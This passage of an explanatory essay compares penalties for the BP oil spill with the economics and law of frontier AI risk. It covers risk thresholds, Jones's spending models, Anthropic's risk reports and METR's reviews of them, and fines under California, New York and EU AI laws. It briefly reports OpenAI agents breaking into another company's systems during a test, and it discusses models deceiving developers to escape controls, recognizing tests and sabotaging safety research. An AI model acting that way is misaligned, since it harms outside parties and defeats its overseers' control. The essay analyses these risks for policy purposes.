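In a separate criminal case, BP pleaded guilty in 2012 to crimes that included eleven counts of seaman's manslaughter, and agreed to pay $4 billion. About $1.26 billion of that was fines, and the rest went to wildlife conservation and scientific research. Stopping the leak and cleaning up the oil cost about $14 billion more, and businesses and individuals had their own claims. BP later put its total cost at about $65 billion.

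### The drilling moratorium

On May 28, 2010, while the well was still leaking, the Interior Department also suspended for six months the drilling of new wells in water deeper than 500 feet. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplies drilling rigs, sued along with other companies. One group of these companies employed more than 10,000 people, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2010).

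Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on June 22. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), he found no evidence that the Interior Secretary had considered any alternative or weighed safety against the policy of making offshore leases available for development. Venable (2010), a law firm for the companies, highlighted his description of it as a "blanket, generic, indeed punitive, moratorium".

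Feldman compared drilling to flying and asked whether one dangerous airplane made every airplane dangerous. A lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* replied that after a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. The lawyer's comparison fits better because in June nobody yet knew why the well had blown out or whether other rigs had the same weakness. But the department still had to explain why it needed to stop every rig, and it explained this badly in its first order.

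On July 12 the department withdrew the order and issued another with a longer justification. The new order defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of water depth, but covered much the same drilling. The Fifth Circuit then declined to rule on the first moratorium because the injunction against it no longer had any effect. Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011 for defying him (Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011)), but the appeals court reversed that finding in 2012. No appeals court decided whether such a pause would be lawful if well explained.

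The department lifted the second moratorium on October 12, 2010, several weeks early. The first new permit for the kind of drilling it had stopped came at the end of February 2011, so in practice the pause lasted about nine months.

The moratorium seems to have led to fewer job losses than the industry feared. A government study in September 2010 estimated that it might temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. In 2014 the economist Joseph Aldy compared employment in Gulf Coast counties with employment elsewhere and found that jobs and wages had risen in the Louisiana parishes most dependent on oil. The moratorium may still have reduced employment, because Aldy measured its effect combined with those of the spill and the clean-up, which employed up to 48,000 people at its peak. Many drilling companies also kept their crews on because they expected the pause to end soon.

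### Did offshore drilling become safer?

The rules became stricter after the spill. No federal rule had required the pressure test that BP misread. In October 2010 the Interior Department made the test mandatory, required engineers to certify how companies sealed their wells, and told operators to adopt written safety programs. It also split up the agency that had both promoted drilling and policed it. In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety, modeled partly on INPO, the nuclear operators' institute. But the center belongs to the oil industry's main lobbying group, and no insurer requires companies to join it.

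A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the industry had become better at managing the risk of a major accident, although progress was uneven. That conclusion rests more on expert judgment than on measurement, because large blowouts are so rare that several years without one are weak evidence of improvement. In 2016, Congress's auditors had reported that the new safety agency still had long-standing weaknesses in investigating accidents and enforcing its rules.

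The effect of the penalties is even harder to isolate. Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but the act that raised the penalties also phased out single-hulled tankers. And the per-barrel penalty was already law when BP drilled the Macondo well. The decisions that the judge criticized saved BP and its partners about $13.5 million. Considering only the $5.5 billion penalty, those savings were not worth the risk if the decisions raised the chance of such a spill by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Considering the full $65 billion, the break-even point is about a fiftieth of a percentage point. A company that made this calculation would have repeated the test. The supervisor on the rig was probably not making it, which is a good reason for having specific rules as well as large fines.

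The Interior Department has since weakened some of those rules. It tightened its standards for blowout preventers in 2016, but in 2019 it let companies apply to test the preventers every 21 days instead of every 14, and dropped a plan to have government-approved inspectors check them. It restored some of the 2016 protections in 2023. In 2025, to increase production, it relaxed a limit on pumping oil from reservoirs at different pressures through a single well.

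## Estimating the harms and benefits of frontier AI

AI has caused no catastrophe so far, so anyone who weighs the dangers of frontier AI against its value has to estimate both. By contrast, a court can estimate how many barrels leaked in an oil spill, and nuclear insurers had a few accidents to learn from. Regulators of aircraft and reactors have long dealt with a milder form of this problem, often by deciding in advance how much risk is too much.

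### Numerical limits on risk

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe several in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which depends partly on the cost of precautions, much as in the Hand formula.

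Koessler and colleagues want AI companies and regulators to set similar limits. A limit might be that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a set number of percentage points. Setting the number in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that the risk is acceptable. It also helps the company divide its safety budget sensibly between dangers.

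The difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably. The proposal therefore uses them indirectly:

1. A company or regulator sets the risk threshold.
2. Analysts trace how a model could lead to the harm. They work out which abilities would push the risk over the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back down.
3. The company tests each model for those abilities, and adds the safeguards if it finds them.

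A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safeguards. Testing whether a model has that ability is easier than estimating a probability of harm. Training computation, which several AI laws use to define frontier developers, is even easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to choose which models to examine.

If releasing a model raises the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon by 0.01 percentage points, and such a weapon would kill a million people, the release causes 100 expected deaths. Whether that is acceptable depends on the model's benefits and the cost of making it safer. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide what level of risk is acceptable. They also warn that a company will be tempted to produce a low risk estimate if it needs one to release its product.

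At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Under the promise, they could define those thresholds by capability instead of probability.

### What removing a 1% risk is worth

American agencies compare deaths with money by using a value of about $10 million per statistical life. This value measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

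The economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI. For Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the starting point is one multiplication:

1% × $10 million = $100,000.

Removing a 1% risk of death would be worth more to an average American than a year of US output per person, about $85,000. The value is so high because the average person has decades left to live. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost over that time, at 5% to 10% of income a year. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, although Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

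The calculation counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that this is the right basis for public policy. Counting everyone who might ever live would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which a democratic government could not impose. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### How much to spend on safety

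The $100,000 is the most that removing the whole risk could be worth. How much to spend depends on how far the money reduces the risk. Jones models a single danger of extinction about ten years away:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, x is the amount spent and α is how quickly spending works. People should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of ordinary consumption. At that point

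s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones's cautious values are 0.01, 1% and 180, which give 1.8% of income.

The main calculation is less cautious. It assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable, and that spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

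| Assumption | Best yearly spending, % of output |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's output eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's output eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2 |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

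Very effective spending lowers the total, because less of it is needed.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the risk at random between 0% and 2% and varied the other assumptions too. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them, where the risk was small and safety work achieved little. If the risk in the main calculation were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level would also be zero.

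The weakest assumption is how much each dollar of safety research lowers the chance of extinction. Nobody has measured this, so Jones picks a range. The larger estimates are hard to take literally, since 15.8% of US output is roughly $4.6 trillion a year, far more than anyone knows how to spend on AI safety. The finding that spending 1% would be worthwhile is easier to believe, though even that is close to $300 billion a year.

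### How much risk growth could justify

An earlier paper puts the benefits of AI on the scale as well. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using advanced AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a yearly risk of extinction. Society should continue for as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v(c) is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption was around $40,000 a person. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk therefore needs at least six points of growth to justify it. Growth of 10% a year would justify a 1% risk but not a 2% risk.

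As people get richer, life becomes more valuable to them relative to money, so at some point they should stop. When that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

A higher γ means that extra money loses value faster. When γ is 1, the formula becomes logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed ū, however rich people become. The results below assume 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk.

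| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In every row, people stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. To reach that point, they have to become 55 times richer if γ is 1, but only 57% richer if γ is 2.

Jones's second model treats extinction as a one-time risk at the moment society adopts the AI, and lets the AI lengthen lives. Let U be everyone's well-being added up over time, with later years counting for less. The highest risk worth accepting is

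δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. In half of the cases, the death rate also halves, which raises life expectancy to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
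|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it about sixfold. This is because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve well-being in a given year, but extra years keep adding to the total. Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing, since infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction when γ is 1 or less.

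Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, to about 3% when γ is 2. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because the model then adds up an enormous future in which everybody lives twice as long.

The model also allows only two choices, to adopt the AI now or never. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, an essay that builds on Jones's paper, adds the option of pausing to work on safety. It also allows the economy to grow without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Similarly, a 29% risk might be worth taking if it were the only way to live to 200, but not if five more years of safety work would bring the same medicine at a much lower risk. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk is still falling. The model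 also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, but many readers will think extinction is worse.

### What AI has delivered so far

Measured economic gains are much smaller than those in Jones's scenarios. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

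At $85,000 of output per person, that gain is worth about $100 to $750 per person a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, even $750 would compensate for a yearly risk of death of only about 1 in 13,000. Gains ten times as large would compensate for a risk of about 1 in 1,300. A 1% risk of death spread over two decades is about 1 in 2,000 a year, so gains that large could outweigh it, but the 2024 gains could not. Output figures leave out some benefits, such as free services and discoveries that have not yet reached patients.

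AI capabilities have advanced considerably since 2024. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that AI agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. Some of the clearest evidence of faster research comes from AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

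Narayanan and Kapoor expect the wider economy to change much more slowly. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it showed up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and law firms may need to reorganize in a similar way before they get the full value of AI.

If they are right, 10% growth is a poor guess for the near future, and the risk worth taking is smaller than in Jones's tables. They argue that the risks, too, arise mainly when people deploy AI widely, but this is less convincing because some dangers can arise inside the developer. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. A developer can also use a new model for its own research as soon as the model works, long before a hospital approves it.

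### How likely a catastrophe is

In the largest survey that Jones cites, Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 AI researchers about the existential risk from AI. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the averages were above 10% because a minority gave much larger figures. Jones's main calculation uses a more cautious 1%.

Agreeing on the size of the risk would not settle whether to take it, because the answer also depends on other assumptions. A 5% risk is almost exactly the maximum that 10% growth could justify when γ is 2, but more than twice the maximum when γ is 3. If AI would also double lifespans, a 5% risk is easily acceptable in either case.

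Anthropic publishes its risk ratings in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave a rating of "very low, but not fully negligible" to the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. In August 2026, the company raised its rating for misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

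These ratings are consistent with the survey because they cover a company's existing models, whereas the researchers were thinking about AI that nobody has built yet. But "low" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. By Jones's arithmetic, removing the risk would be worth $100,000 per person in the first case and $1,000 in the second. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries very rarely set limits in words alone.

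### METR's reviews of Anthropic's ratings

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the chain of claims behind the August rating. Anthropic argues, among other things, that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It also acknowledges that it could be wrong if abilities jump suddenly as models grow or if models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

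METR has reviewed several of these ratings. It examined misalignment in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) and again in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the August rating. It examined the danger from AI that automates research in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the February rating, and again in November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

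| Anthropic's rating | Subject | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026: very low | Misalignment | Agreed, but found some of the supporting claims weak |
| February 2026: very low | Automated research | Evidence did not adequately support the rating |
| August 2026: low | Misalignment | Agreed as a best guess |
| August 2026: low | Automated research | Agreed, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

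In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the rating, but their findings are worrying. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

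The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its November work on automated research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusion. Later that month, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

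### Are the estimates too uncertain to use?

A skeptic can reasonably question why anyone should give weight to such poor estimates. If γ is 1, raising the yearly risk in Jones's first model from 1% to 2% changes the recommendation from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all, and no evidence can distinguish those two risks. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assign probabilities to their own predictions. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

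A government that ignores a risk because it is uncertain is in effect treating it as zero. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2% should value removing it at $100,000 a person, the same as if it were 1%. Most of Jones's simulations supported spending at least 1% of output on safety, even though the risk varied widely among them. Whether to stop AI altogether depends much more on the inputs.

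One response to the uncertainty is precaution, which means assuming the worst until developers show otherwise. This works well when waiting does little harm. But if AI could halve the death rate, as in Jones's optimistic case, about 1.7 million American lives would be lost for each year of delay. Counting only those lives, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. The case for waiting therefore depends on what developers and governments would do with the time.

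Another response is to pay for better information. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the developer should not release the model. Now suppose a test costs $1 billion and delays the release, at a loss of another $5 billion in benefits.

- If the test catches every flaw, testing first is worth about $40 billion.
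- If it misses a quarter of them, testing is still worth about $16 billion.
- If it misses half, the model is too dangerous to release even after passing, so the test is worthless.

Better tests are valuable even when people can't agree on the underlying risk, but only if someone knows roughly how often the tests fail, so METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods matter a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor would also make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, along with resilience, the ability to withstand failures that nobody predicted.

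Developers and governments can also prefer steps that they can undo. Economists have found that delaying a technology can be worthwhile when its harms are irreversible, because waiting leaves time to learn. A developer can give a model to a few hundred testers and observe the results before widening access. It can also withdraw a hosted model if something goes wrong, but not a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) it has published, because other people will have copies.

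## Fines in the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union

Nobody can yet reliably measure the risk of a frontier model, so legislators have had to choose who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have let a court punish a developer for taking an unreasonable risk. The laws that California and New York adopted leave the decision to the developer, which must publish its safety rules and follow them. The maximum fine also fell, from a share of a model's training cost to $1 million for a first violation.

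### SB 1047 and unreasonable risk

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

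The bill's central rule barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negligence law also uses the word "unreasonable", so a court would probably have compared the risk with the cost of reducing it, much as in the Hand formula.

The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the maximum for a later violation was 30%. Courts were to price that computing power at average cloud rates. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, so the maximum first fine would be about $14 million. Training a model with seven times as much computing power would cost nearly $1 billion, and the maximum first fine would be almost $100 million.

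Under this formula, the fine grows with the size of the model, whereas fines under the Clean Water Act grow with the amount of oil spilled. A model's size is only a rough guide to its danger. The maximum fine would also fall as chips became cheaper, even if the models were just as dangerous.

In August 2024, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, legislators introduced a bigger weakness by limiting the state's power to punish unsafe practices before they caused harm. The final version allowed these fines only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its tests without causing such harm or threat would usually have owed nothing, although the state could still have asked a court to order it to comply.

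Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialized ones may be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on stronger evidence. The point about size has some merit, but a law can start with the largest models without implying that the others are safe. Newsom did not object to the size of the fines. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", which is hard to reconcile with the $1 million cap in the law he signed a year later.

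### SB 53 and the developer's own promises

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

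SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework that describes how it tests for and responds to catastrophic risks, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law defines these risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no safety standard for the framework to meet. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

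The penalty section, which appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer commits a violation if it:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
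- breaks its own framework.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the fine. The rule on frameworks matters most because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. It also encourages vague promises, since a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise of two weeks of outside testing for every model.

The committee's analysis lists what legislators gave up to reduce opposition. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum fine of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators also excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

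They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the reporting duty therefore probably depended on a different clause, every part of which lawyers could dispute. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

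SB 53 also has a gap for developers with little revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing must still report incidents and publish basic information about its models. But the penalty section covers only large developers, so it sets no fine if the laboratory fails to do so.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Unlike SB 1047, it did not make the fine depend on whether harm had occurred.

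Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The figures for the fines come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

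| | Bill of June 2025 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general ban, but the developer must follow its own framework |
| Definition of a large developer | More than $100 million spent on computing power for training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
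| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

Hochul's objection about specificity was fair, because a developer could not have known in advance how much risk a court would call unreasonable. But courts apply equally vague standards to doctors and factory owners, and the legislature could have kept the ban and asked a regulator to explain it. The amendment gives rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services, so New York may still add detail to the duties that remain.

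Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists several ways in which the amended law is tougher than SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and help pay for the regulator. A large developer that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day, which is trivial for such a company. But the law also forbids it to develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement, and the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction. An order to stop operating would cost the developer far more than any fine, just as a shutdown costs a nuclear plant more than the maximum penalty.

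The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York has not yet had a chance to enforce it.

### The EU's fines and power over the market

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

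The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also impose these fines on a developer that withholds information, supplies incorrect information or refuses to let officials evaluate a model. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

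Turnover indicates what a company can afford, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, Google could be fined up to roughly $12 billion, about thirty times OpenAI's maximum for the same violation. The maximum fine is never less than €15 million, which matters most for a laboratory with little revenue, because a maximum based only on turnover would be very small.

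The Commission can also request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. Losing the market could cost more than the fine. If Europe provided a fifth of a company's $13 billion in annual revenue, withdrawing its products there for six months would cost it $1.3 billion, while the maximum fine would be $390 million. Such requests have less effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

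European law leaves much of the weighing to developers as well. Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. The Commission considers their commitments under the code when it sets a fine. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers that had signed the code as complying with state requirements too. SB 53 does not do this, although it allows the state to accept certain federal rules as equivalent.

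The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the act postponed the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is little time for a case of this kind, since the Commission took two years to fine the social network X under another digital law.

### What it would take to deter a large developer

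A fine deters a company that considers only money if

chance of having to pay × size of the fine > what the violation saves.

OpenAI had revenue of about $13.1 billion in 2025, according to press reports, so its maximum fine under the EU act in 2026 is about $393 million. SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which OpenAI took in about every 40 minutes at that rate. OpenAI does not publish the cost of training its models, so the SB 1047 figures below assume that the computing power for training cost $1 billion.

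The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to outweigh three savings: $200,000 from not preparing a required report, $5 million from cutting short the tests that the developer's framework promises, and the $145 million that the developer in Ramakrishnan's example saves by choosing basic safety measures over comprehensive ones.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance needed if it saves $200,000 | If it saves $5 million | If it saves $145 million |
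|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 20% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| RAISE Act as amended, later violation | $3 million | 7% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| RAISE bill of June 2025, later violation | $30 million | Under 1% | 17% | Cannot deter |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | Under 1% | 5% | Cannot deter |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | Under 1% | 2% | 48% |
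| EU AI Act | $393 million | Under 1% | 1% | 37% |

These percentages are minimums, since regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. SB 1047 looks better in the table than it would have been in practice, because the state could not have collected the fine until the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

California could increase the total fine by counting several violations, but the penalty section of SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. If a developer skipped ten promised tests and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $10 million. That would be enough to cancel a $5 million saving if the state caught half of such cases. Cancelling the $145 million saving at the same detection rate would take 290 violations.

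The chance of getting caught also varies with the duty, and the violations that save a developer the most money are often the hardest to find. Anyone can check a company's website for a missing framework, so its absence will almost certainly be noticed. But only employees may know about a shortened test or an unreported incident. SB 53 provides no inspectors, and legislators removed the audits, so the state depends on whistleblowers, journalists and outside watchdogs.

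### Enforcement so far

California has not yet announced any fines under SB 53. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

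OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested the model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute shows how hard it will be to enforce the rule on frameworks. OpenAI wrote the document, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether the safeguards applied. American courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but they tend to read an ambiguous penalty law in favor of the defendant. No court has decided which approach applies to a framework that the company wrote and the state enforces.

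California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 over the July break-in. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office served the company with a subpoena on September 29 and was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. The state sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which resembles a violation of SB 53, but its caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance.

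From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the developers.

### Are small fines enough for disclosure duties?

The best argument for small fines is that disclosure costs developers little and a late report injures nobody. Developers already publish long safety documents with their models, so most of them need little pressure to comply. Breaking the law would also hurt a company's reputation with customers, a loss that the law firm Steptoe mentions alongside the fines in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million "a high ceiling" that will probably encourage companies to comply. The information is useful even if the fines are small, because regulators need to learn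 which precautions work before they can require them.

That case holds for paperwork, but it is much weaker when revealing the information would cost the developer money. Suppose a developer discovers before a launch that its safeguards fail, and that admitting this would delay $50 million of sales. Writing the report might cost $200,000, but hiding the problem saves the developer whatever the delay would cost. A $1 million fine is then a minor business expense, even if the state is certain to discover the truth. The opioid distributors were in a similar position because the fine for not reporting a suspicious order was tiny next to the profits from a steady customer.

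Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 requires very little of companies, which only have to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it. That makes a severe fine for lying easier to justify, since a company that finds its plan too demanding can change it openly.

Legislators could have kept the $10 million cap without threatening companies with a fine that large for a late document, because SB 53 ties the fine to the severity of the violation. A court could have fined a careless company $10,000 and one that concealed a disaster $10 million. A high cap gives an attorney general more power to press for a settlement in a weak case, which is a reasonable worry when the law is new and its terms are unclear. Applying the higher limit only to deliberate concealment would have addressed most of that worry.

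### Federal preemption in December 2026

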